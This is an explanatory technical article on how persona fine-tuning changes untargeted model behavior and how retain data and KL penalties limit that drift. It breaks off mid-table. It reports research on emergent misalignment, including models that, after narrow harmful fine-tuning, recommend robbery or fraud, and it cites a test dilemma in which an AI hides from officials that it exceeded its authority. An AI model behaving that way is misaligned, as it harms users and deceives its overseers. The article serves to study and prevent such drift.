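# Retain Data and KL Anchoring to a Reference Model in Persona Fine-Tuning

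## Persona fine-tuning and its effects on untargeted behavior

Persona fine-tuning is further training that gives a language model a chosen character, trait or value. For example, a company may want its assistant to sound playful, or to stay candid with users who would prefer flattery. The training usually instills the intended behavior, called the target trait, but it often also changes answers on topics the developer did not mean to affect. These unintended changes are called spillover. Retain data and KL anchoring are two methods of limiting spillover by keeping the trained model's behavior close to what it was before.

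### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model takes in text and returns probabilities. The text arrives in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token in its vocabulary the model computes the probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of the United States is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Washington" and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of alternatives. To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

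p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In a chat product, the prompt x usually begins with a system prompt, followed by the user's question. The system prompt is a set of instructions that fixes the context or role, and the user may never see it. Changing it changes the distribution over answers without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights. The developer collects prompts together with the answers the model ought to give, then adjusts the weights until those answers become more probable. The quantity to be minimized is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

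L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and T for the number of tokens in the answer. In a worked example from *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026), a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. Developers commonly leave the prompt out of the sum. For example, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) masked the system prompt and the user's messages so that they computed the loss only on the assistant's answers.

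Adjusting every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many experiments train a LoRA adapter instead. The original weight matrices stay fixed, and each gets two thin trainable matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and it serves as the standard for what should stay the same. When fine-tuning trains an adapter, one extra pass through the model with the adapter switched off gives the reference model's probabilities and uses hardly any additional memory, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

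### Where persona data come from

Companies say little about how they shape their assistants' characters. Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that the public literature had left character training largely unexplored as of mid-2026, and that nobody outside the companies knows its core trade-offs. The general method is fairly clear, though, and most of the data are synthetic. Anthropic introduced character training with its Claude 3 models, and Amanda Askell, who worked on it, has described the procedure. Researchers write down traits, and the model generates questions relevant to each trait that users might ask. The model then writes answers and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an open recipe that starts from a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements of character. A teacher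 model writes answers with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student model learns to prefer those answers without the prompt.

Prompts written to train a trait mostly cover situations where that trait can show. Training a humorous persona requires questions that leave room for a joke, and even thousands of them cover only a small part of what users will ask.

The fine-tuning loss only has terms for the answer tokens in the training set. If that set is several thousand questions about car maintenance, two fine-tuned models that answer all of them identically will have equal losses, even if they differ completely on medicine or money. Their behavior on other topics depends on where the weights started and on which adjustments lowered the loss fastest. Since the same weights compute the answer to every prompt, an adjustment made for one question shifts the probabilities on others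 too.

Developers rely on this generalization, because a persona that appeared only on the training questions would be useless. But the mechanism that carries the trait to new prompts also carries whatever else the training examples had in common, and the loss gives the developer no way to specify one without the other.

### A rewarded habit that left its persona

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers the best-documented case from a commercial product, a harmless one. It traces how ChatGPT came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in its metaphors. The evidence concerns ordinary persona training in a deployed model and involves no harmful data.

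OpenAI staff first investigated ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming. Mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

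A playful system prompt could explain some of that. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The audit compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The people who set the reward wanted to encourage playfulness and did not intend to favor creature words, but answers that mentioned goblins were scored as playful.

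The reward applied only under the Nerdy system prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that prompt. Reusing the model's own output probably strengthened the habit, because answers that mentioned goblins went into later supervised training data. A search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

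OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. Although it never launched with Nerdy, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them.

This evidence has limits. OpenAI reconstructed the causes afterwards and did not train a second model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. The growth was also similar in both conditions only in relative terms, so the absolute rate could still have been much lower outside the persona. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic claim that a habit learned under one system prompt can appear under others. In its controlled experiments on small open models, how far goblin mentions spread varied widely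 with the system prompt used in training.

### Eleven characters, eleven yardsticks

Shifts in values are harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count once someone notices them, and a developer who tests only for the target trait will miss them. To measure these shifts systematically, the 2026 study *Side Effects of Character Training* compared eleven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each version was trained on a different constitution with the Open Character Training recipe, then scored on all eleven constitutions. The traits include humor, poeticism, remorse, sarcasm, sycophancy, a loving disposition and general goodness. One constitution, misalignment, describes a deliberately malicious assistant, while the rest are typical of ordinary character training.

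The scores come from a method for comparing models' values without human labels, introduced in *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2026). Two models answer the same moral dilemma. A third model, which is not told who wrote the answers, judges which one better fits a given constitution or declares a tie. A statistical model uses many such judgments to estimate how much each model, as a judge, favors each of the others. The final score gives more weight to judges that themselves score well. It is reported on a scale called Elo, after the chess ratings, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the underlying score. The drift study used 200 dilemmas per run and set the untrained Qwen model at zero.

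The trained models gained an average of 156 points on their own constitutions, or about two and a half times the original score. The sycophancy persona gained the most (+241), followed by the humor (+226) and mathematical (+223) personas. The training worked, and the other 110 entries in the table show its side effects.

The clearest pattern is in the goodness scores. Training on goodness raised the score by only 15 points, and training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered it, even the loving persona, which might have been expected to help. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests saturation as the most likely reason. Qwen's makers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the score had little room to rise and almost any change would lower it. If this is right, spillover is most likely to affect behavior that a developer has already trained into the model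 and no longer thinks about.

The study gives more attention to a second result, that the sarcasm-trained model scored +140 on the misalignment constitution, higher than the +115 of the model trained to be misaligned. There is some reason to doubt this score. In one dilemma, an AI system that runs a city's traffic can hide from officials that it has exceeded its authority. The sarcasm-trained model ironically called the idea delightfully Orwellian, and the judge took this as pleasure in deception, though many human readers would take it as criticism of the plan. The judge also found significant misalignment in a response that recommended a proper fail-safe for medical devices. Part of the +140 may therefore reflect how literally small models read irony. The study acknowledges the related problem that a misaligned model may be a poor judge of anything, and its findings rest on one base model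 and one collection of dilemmas.

The paper also tested the untrained model with each constitution as a system prompt. With prompting, the link between sarcasm and misalignment did not appear, and several of the unrelated prompts raised the goodness score. The loss of goodness therefore seems to come from changing the weights, since the same character descriptions did much less damage as prompts.

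A developer could easily overlook this drift. Maiya and colleagues found that their training recipe had little or no effect on common benchmarks of general capability. Drift is also not limited to Qwen or to colorful personalities. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training models to avoid risk also increased their preference for short-term reward in every model tested, although most other indicators, including power-seeking, moved only slightly.

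### Emergent misalignment

Much larger effects appear when the training data are harmful. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Domingues and colleagues set out stricter conditions. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in harmful behavior, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the model's behavior must have changed, not just its competence. A model that gives more bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice does not qualify, because the harmful content is within the training domain.

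Kaczér and colleagues measured the size of the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice from a single field, then asking it 24 open-ended general questions. Another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence on scales of 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

| Training domain | Misaligned answers to general questions after harmful training | After training on sound answers in the same domain |
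|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 0.33% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 0.00% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 0.12% |
| Code | 4.01% | 1.34% |

Before any training, the rate was 0.08%. The last column shows that for the three kinds of advice, the content of the answers caused the increase, since training on sound answers in the same fields barely changed the rate. Each figure comes from a single run. The rate also depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored the average shift on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable behavior. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, and the scores had no clear relation to model size.

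Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) attributes this to personas the model learned from its original training text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also found a direction in the model's activations that is most active on text spoken by morally dubious characters. Increasing activity along this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned versions. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona because that makes the bad car advice more probable, which lowers the loss, and the persona's other behavior is strengthened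 too.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this and conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They could predict how much harm a question would elicit from its distance to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. The disagreement affects how to prevent the harm. If the cause is a shift in the model's general character, examples of good conduct on almost any topic might keep it from shifting, but if harm spreads by proximity, protection has to cover questions close to the training data.

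Most tests of protective methods use emergent misalignment, because a jump in misalignment from 0.08% to 25% is easy to detect. A method that prevents this jump might not have kept goblins out of ChatGPT's responses or preserved the goodness of a model trained to be loving, so those effects need separate evidence.

### Two ways to limit spillover

The plain loss has no term for behavior outside the persona data, and both methods add one. Mixing in retain data expands the training set with prompts on which the model should keep its original behavior, together with answers that show that behavior. KL anchoring adds to the loss a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model on chosen prompts. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

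With either retain data or KL anchoring, the developer has to decide what to protect and how strongly. No set of prompts covers everything users might ask, and few people would have thought to include one that guards against unwanted mentions of goblins. The protection can also be too strong, since a model held exactly to its old probabilities on every prompt would show no spillover but would also never acquire the trait.

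## Retain data: prompts, answers and proportion

To use retain data, a developer scatters the retain examples, each a prompt with its answer, through the persona data. A training set for a playful tutor might hold 5,000 playful explanations and 500 plain answers to questions about medicines, contracts and bank accounts. Training then runs as usual. If p is the share of retain examples in the mixture, the average loss is

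L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_trait(θ) + p · L_retain(θ)

where L_trait and L_retain are the cross-entropy losses on the two parts of the data. An adjustment that makes playful explanations more probable and plain medical answers less probable lowers the first term but raises the second. Training therefore favors adjustments that leave the medical answers alone.

The retain examples have to be present throughout training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks one after another: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. Mixing in examples of the earlier tasks eliminated the forgetting. Kaczér and colleagues likewise spread their retain examples evenly through the fine-tuning data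 and put them in the same chat format, so that layout alone did not set them apart.

### Choosing the prompts

The simplest source of prompts is an existing collection. Kaczér and colleagues drew a random sample from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic set of requests and answers on many subjects. Developers can also choose data to preserve particular abilities. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose makers published its post-training data. Jupiter-N's developers mixed some of those data with new outputs from the unmodified Nemotron. They could steer the new outputs toward the abilities they wanted to keep, such as chat, instruction following and reasoning.

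Most open models are released without their training data, but the model can generate prompts. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user request. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a set that should resemble the requests in the model's original fine-tuning data.

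Marek and colleagues doubt that chat models do this reliably, because developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's answers and so never train the model to write the user's side. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it produced documents like the general text used in pretraining. The first three samples were a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

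Documents of this kind can help preserve knowledge, but they don't include users' requests for advice. Persona training mostly changes how a model answers people, so a developer has good reason to include retain prompts that look like real conversations.

### Where the answers come from

The answers can come from a human writer, another model or the reference model. The source matters even when all three would give the same advice, because training on an answer raises the probability of its exact words. Training on outside answers therefore teaches the model the writer's vocabulary, typical length, formatting and readiness to refuse. Answers from the reference model are already in the model's own style.

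A short calculation shows why self-generated answers leave the model alone. The gradient tells training how to change the weights. At the start, the weights equal those of the reference model, θ₀, and the average gradient over answers sampled from it is

Σ_y p(y | x; θ₀) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ₀) = Σ_y ∇ p(y | x; θ₀) = ∇ 1 = 0

Training on an answer sampled from the original model makes that answer more probable and others less so, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. Over many samples, these changes cancel until the persona examples move the weights. After that, they pull the model back toward its old distribution, so replay approximates a forward KL penalty. The cancellation is exact only if the developer samples from the model's unaltered probabilities and keeps every sample, and any single answer still adds some noise.

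With outside answers, the pushes do not cancel even at the start. Marek and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language, and tracking forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so they mixed in data from another model family, OLMo 3, as a substitute. Ordinary training on this substitute caused more forgetting than using no retain data, but training on text sampled from Llama itself did not. They think the likely reason is that the OLMo text was one more new distribution to learn. *MixSD* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, also attributes part of forgetting to the mismatch between outside answers and the model's own distribution.

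Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found that a model's own text can work better as retain data than its pretraining data. They trained OLMo-1B on mathematical questions, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 1.59% to 29.49%. The model's average on general benchmarks fell from 29.50 to 23.55. Adding an equal amount of its original pretraining text brought the average back only to 24.73 and cut the mathematics score to 15.09%. The same amount of self-generated text gave an average of 27.38 and a mathematics score of 26.00%. The researchers suspect that noise in real web text explains the difference.

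The second experiment tracked a habit of style, which is closer to what persona training might disturb. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, often writes "Wait" and then corrects a mistake. On medical questions it did so 4.89 times per response. Fine-tuning on a medical dataset cut this to 2.37, while adding text the model had generated itself kept it at 4.22. The model trained with the added text also scored higher on the medical tests, at 52.48 compared with 48.13 without it.

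Self-generated answers can also do harm if the retain prompts overlap with the new ones. When Bansal and Sanghavi trained OLMo on both the new answers and its own old answers to the questions in the mathematics set, its GSM8K score dropped to 19.71% because each question had two conflicting answers. The equivalent in persona fine-tuning would be to include both a playful and a plain answer to the same question, with nothing in the prompt to show which the developer wants.

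These experiments taught models mathematics, medicine, facts or programming rather than a persona, and mostly measured knowledge and skill. They support the argument about answer sources but don't show how large the effect is for character.

### Stale answers

Developers often reuse an older model's answers because they have already checked them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) distinguishes two risks of doing so. Specification staleness occurs when the developer's guidelines have changed since the answers were written, so training on the old answers teaches an outdated policy. Capability staleness occurs when a weaker model wrote the answers, and training on them can make the newer model worse.

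They tested the second risk while training models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. This is ordinary behavioral training with no harmful data. Each training prompt was a multiple-choice question in which the user favored a wrong answer, and the target was an answer to the same question with the user's opinion removed. The model about to be trained wrote the fresh targets, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the stale ones. These pairs are not strictly retain data, since they aim to change behavior on the altered prompts, but the comparison isolates the effect of where the answers come from. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, with no user opinion in the questions.

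| Model | Before training | Fresh answers | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0% | 61.6% | 52.8% |

Training with stale answers gave worse results than training with fresh ones for every model, but the loss was severe only for Gemini and the smallest Gemma. Stale answers also made Gemini more sycophantic, although the training was meant to reduce sycophancy. Gemini avoided sycophancy 86.0% of the time before training, 81.4% after training with stale answers, and 89.2% after training with fresh ones.

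A second experiment, on resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse), gave a less clear result. Here the stale answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only slightly lower on MMLU with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash (84.9%) than with its own (85.4%). In one test of harmless requests that look harmful, it answered 87.5% with the stale answers and 73.1% with its own. Irpan and colleagues call the evidence on capability staleness mixed and suggest that the previous generation may not have been outdated enough to do damage. GPT-3.5-Turbo also came from a different company, so its unfamiliar style may have done as much damage as its weakness.

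Answers sampled fresh from the reference model reproduce its faults. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the plain version of the request. A developer who samples retain answers needs a similar filter, or training will reinforce bad answers along with good ones.

### Retain data against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the most detailed test of retain data in chat models. They trained the models on deliberately harmful data, so their results concern emergent misalignment rather than the milder spillover of ordinary persona training.

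The researchers used the same four harmful datasets as in their baseline runs (legal, medical and security advice, and insecure code) and fine-tuned both Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 7B model. Each run trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for one pass over the 5,400 examples. They added retain examples equal to 1, 5, 20 or 50% of the fine-tuning data (54 to 2,700 examples).

GPT-4o-mini then judged answers to the same 24 general questions, with the same thresholds for misalignment. Any answer that scored below 50 on coherence counted as incoherent. The table shows the results for the 7B model trained on harmful medical advice, with answers to WildGuardMix prompts either taken from the dataset or sampled from the original Qwen model.

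| Retain data added | Misaligned, dataset answers | Incoherent, dataset answers | Misaligned, self-generated answers | Incoherent, self-generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 11.21% | 19.75% | 11.21% |
| 1% | 12.67% | 12.42% | 12.39% | 8.92% |
| 5% | 4.42% | 13.33% | 4.50% | 9.17% |
| 20% | 3.13% | 28.30% | 4.92% | 12.71% |
| 50% | 0.52% | 29.57% | 0.62% | 14.54% |

Adding 270 ordinary examples (the 5% setting) removed more than three quarters of the misalignment. But when the answers came from the dataset itself, adding more examples made the model much less coherent, and at 50% nearly three in ten of its answers to general questions were incoherent. Legal and security advice followed the same pattern. For code, incoherence ended at about its starting level.

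An incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, so a model that produces more nonsense will appear safer. But the added incoherence was not the main cause of the improvement, because the self-generated answers reduced misalignment about as much while incoherence stayed close to its original level.

The benefit of self-generated answers was clearer in the 32B model. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice alone made 35.42% of its general answers misaligned and 5.42% incoherent. With 20% retain data, misalignment fell to 3.17% and incoherence was 6.58% when using the dataset's answers, compared with 2.25% and 0.40% when using self-generated answers. Across all four datasets, self-generated answers at 20% or more kept incoherence below 1%. Smaller amounts helped less, and at 5%, 11.38% of the medical model's answers were still misaligned and 4.25% were incoherent.

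Retain data barely affected how well the model learned what the fine-tuning was teaching. Harmful medical advice stands in for the target trait here. On held-out medical questions, the 7B model gave misaligned answers 51.73% of the time without retain data and 50.80% with the largest amount of the dataset's answers. The result was similar for a harmless task, answering reading questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen. Accuracy after training was 41.60% without retain data and 40.90% with 5% retain data.

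Each misalignment figure comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as the rise from 4.50% to 4.92% in the self-generated column, are probably noise. The paper labels the self-generated results in its main 7B comparison as the 5% setting, but they match its detailed results for 20%. The figures above come from the detailed results.

### Selecting examples by loss gap

A random sample includes many examples that a misaligned model would answer just as well as the original, and these do little to hold back misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues therefore looked for examples on which the two kinds of model differ most. They deliberately trained several misaligned models on other harmful datasets, never on the one under test. They then computed how improbable each candidate answer was under each model, using the average loss per token. The score for an example d is

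s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_al(d)) / (L_al(d) + ε)

L_mis is the loss averaged over the misaligned models, L_al is the loss of the aligned model, and ε is a small constant. If an answer has a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. A model drifting toward misalignment incurs a higher loss on such an answer, so training on it works against the drift. Dividing by L_al makes the gap relative, and ε keeps short answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking.

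Most of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often comply with harmful requests that aligned models refuse. Training on so many refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

At 7B, using this filter to select only 5% retain data reduced misalignment by an average of 94% across the four datasets. For medical advice, the misalignment rate fell to 1.48%, compared with 4.42% for a random sample, and incoherence fell slightly to 10.62%. Adding more selected data did not cause the sharp rise in incoherence that adding more random data did.

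The advantage was less consistent at 32B, as the misalignment rates with 5% retain data show:

| Harmful training data | Random sample | Selected, refusals kept | Selected, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.83% | 0.21% | 0.33% |
| Legal advice | 3.21% | 13.77% | 4.01% |
| Medical advice | 11.33% | 16.74% | 7.89% |
| Security advice | 5.26% | 14.36% | 5.68% |

For all three kinds of advice, selection without the filter did worse than random sampling. Filtered selection clearly helped only for medical advice. At 20% and 50%, however, it beat random sampling on all four datasets. The method therefore seems to need enough examples and a filter, which the researchers describe as crude.

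Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with a 7B model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. The method also needs a model that already shows the unwanted behavior, and this requirement is harder to meet. Researchers know how to produce emergent misalignment on demand, but a developer who wanted to use the method to prevent a model from overusing goblins would first have needed a model that overused them. The study selected only among the dataset's own answers, and did not test whether combining selection with self-generated answers works better than either alone.

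### How much to mix in

Percentages of retain data are hard to compare across studies because they have different bases. Kaczér and colleagues added retain data to the full fine-tuning set, so their 50% is a third of the combined data. Other researchers fix the total, so each retain example replaces a fine-tuning example.

The proportion of retain data also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) illustrates the difference, although its examples teach the persona rather than preserve older behavior. It describes a persona-training mixture of 300,000 examples, of which 10% concern safety by default and up to 60% in some variants. The published token counts imply that the safety answers are shorter than the rest, so the default 10% of examples supplies only about 6% of the tokens that count toward the loss.

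The lowest estimate of how much is enough comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They carried out 1,500 fine-tuning runs on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using twelve kinds of text and between 0 and 5% pretraining data. They concluded that 1% is enough to prevent most forgetting, at almost no cost to learning the new text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text and fitted this formula:

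loss after = loss before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size. B determines how much a small share of pretraining data helps. For mathematical text, which differs greatly from the pretraining data, B is about 9,100, and using 1% pretraining data shrinks the middle term about 28-fold. For Wikipedia, B is 287, and the same share only halves the term.

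This result does not apply directly to personas. In one typical run, the model had seen about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data by the time it performed best on the new text. Kaczér and colleagues' 1% was 54 examples, and 12.67% of the medical model's general answers were still misaligned. The earlier result also relies on average loss on general text, which can stay almost constant while a model becomes ruder or mentions goblins more often, because such changes affect few tokens.

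Repeating a small retain set does not fully replace having a larger one. Bethune and colleagues also limited the supply of pretraining text, in one case to 32,000 tokens. Very little text was enough for short fine-tuning runs. In longer runs, the same passages repeated so often that the model began to memorize them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

Too much retain data can interfere with learning the new task. In Bansal and Sanghavi's mathematics experiment, adding self-generated text equal to 10% of the fine-tuning set brought the general average back up from 23.55 to 27.59 and lowered the GSM8K score by only about one point, to 28.43%. Raising the amount to 200% barely changed the average but lowered GSM8K to 22.52%. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the one with more retain data made fewer passes over the mathematics data. Longer training might recover part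 of the drop in GSM8K.

Adding retain data takes more compute if the developer keeps the same number of training steps on the new data. If a share ρ of all steps goes to retain data, the total grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.25 for a share of 20% and 2 for 50%. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, consider the extra compute acceptable for most fine-tuning, where data are usually scarcer than compute.

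Kotha and Liang also found that mixing in general data can improve the new skill itself. In tests with 150-million-parameter models, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed up to 1.87 times as much data on the new skill to match the loss reached with the best mixture. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also became better at navigating websites when the training included general instruction data. They suggest that the general data reduce overfitting to a small training set.

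The same benefit might not extend to personas. General text does not conflict with learning to navigate a website, but plain answers in a retain set train the model on the tone that a playful persona is supposed to replace.

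## How a KL penalty anchors a model to its original version

A KL penalty acts directly on a model's probabilities, whereas replay trains the model on particular answers, one sampled token at a time. The trained model and the reference model process the same text, and the training software compares the probabilities they assign to every possible next token. It then adjusts the trained model's weights to shrink the difference.

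KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that difference. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens v, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The logarithm compares a token's probabilities under P and Q, and the factor P(v) makes the sum an average over P. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) usually differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

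### The combined loss

To anchor a persona run, the developer adds the average divergence on retain prompts to the usual loss on the persona data:

L(θ) = L_trait(θ) + λ · (1/N) · Σₓ (1/T) · Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The sums run over N retain prompts x and over the T tokens of an answer y to each prompt. The reference model's distribution over the next token is p₀, and the trained model's is p_θ. The anchoring strength λ weights the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

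*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) used this loss with λ = 0.25 to teach three small models new facts without disturbing their general behavior. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions, and its saved answers were the text for the comparison.

There is less direct evidence about character. *Objective Matters* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless school mathematics data and testing it for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The scores barely drifted with a KL penalty. But they also moved only modestly under ordinary fine-tuning, mostly within the margin of error at small and medium training budgets, so the penalty had little drift to prevent.

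### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a playful tutor and has saved a plain answer to a question about mixing two medicines. The trained model first processes a batch of playful examples, which gives L_trait. It then processes the medicine question and the whole saved answer, and outputs a next-token distribution at every position. The reference model processes the same text in a second forward pass, and neither model generates any text during the step. In a LoRA run, the reference model is the trained model with its adapter switched off.

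The software then compares the two distributions position by position. Inside the model, each token has a raw score, called a logit, which a final operation converts into a probability. For the penalty above, the gradient with respect to the logit of token v is

p_θ(v) − p₀(v)

If the trained model gives "goblin" a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the gradient is 0.099, and the update lowers the score of "goblin". The gradient is zero where the models agree, as they do everywhere before training.

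Backpropagation carries these differences, multiplied by λ, through the network to the trainable weights. The optimizer adds the resulting gradient to the gradient from the playful examples and uses the sum to update the weights. The penalty directly constrains the model only on the text it covers, and affects other prompts only through these shared weights.

Full fine-tuning with a KL penalty requires a second copy of the model in memory, which takes about 14 GB for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. LoRA avoids the second copy, but the run still has to hold both models' next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one distribution takes about 300 KB at two bytes per entry, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 300 MB for each model.

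The extra forward pass also takes time. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the reference pass adds about a third to the computation on the text it covers. With LoRA, the backward pass takes less computation, so the increase is closer to half. Kaczér and colleagues, who applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data themselves, call the overhead negligible, and *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports minimal computational and memory overhead.

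Using separate retain prompts takes more computation because the trained model has to process them too. Each training step in Shi and colleagues' experiments used 32 new examples and 32 retain examples. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340, so most of the computation went to processing the retain examples.

A developer could compute the reference distributions once and save them, because neither the reference model nor the text changes. But the full distributions for 9,600 answers of 340 tokens each would fill about a terabyte, so recomputing them is often more practical.

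### Forward and reverse KL

The loss above uses forward KL, which averages over the reference model's outputs. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the trained model's outputs. Suppose the reference model mentions goblins in one answer in a thousand and the tuned model in one answer in ten. Treating each answer as either containing a goblin or not, the two divergences are

forward: 0.001 · log(0.001/0.10) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.90) ≈ −0.0046 + 0.1043 ≈ 0.100 nats

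reverse: 0.10 · log(0.10/0.001) + 0.90 · log(0.90/0.999) ≈ 0.4605 − 0.0939 ≈ 0.367 nats

The probability of a goblin mention has risen a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.10, but forward KL weights this change by only 0.001. Nearly all of the forward penalty comes from the fall in ordinary answers, from 0.999 to 0.90. Reverse KL weights the rise in goblin mentions by 0.10, so that rise dominates the penalty.

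If the model loses a habit instead, the values swap. The table also lists the gradient on the habit's logit, which measures how strongly each penalty opposes the change.

| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
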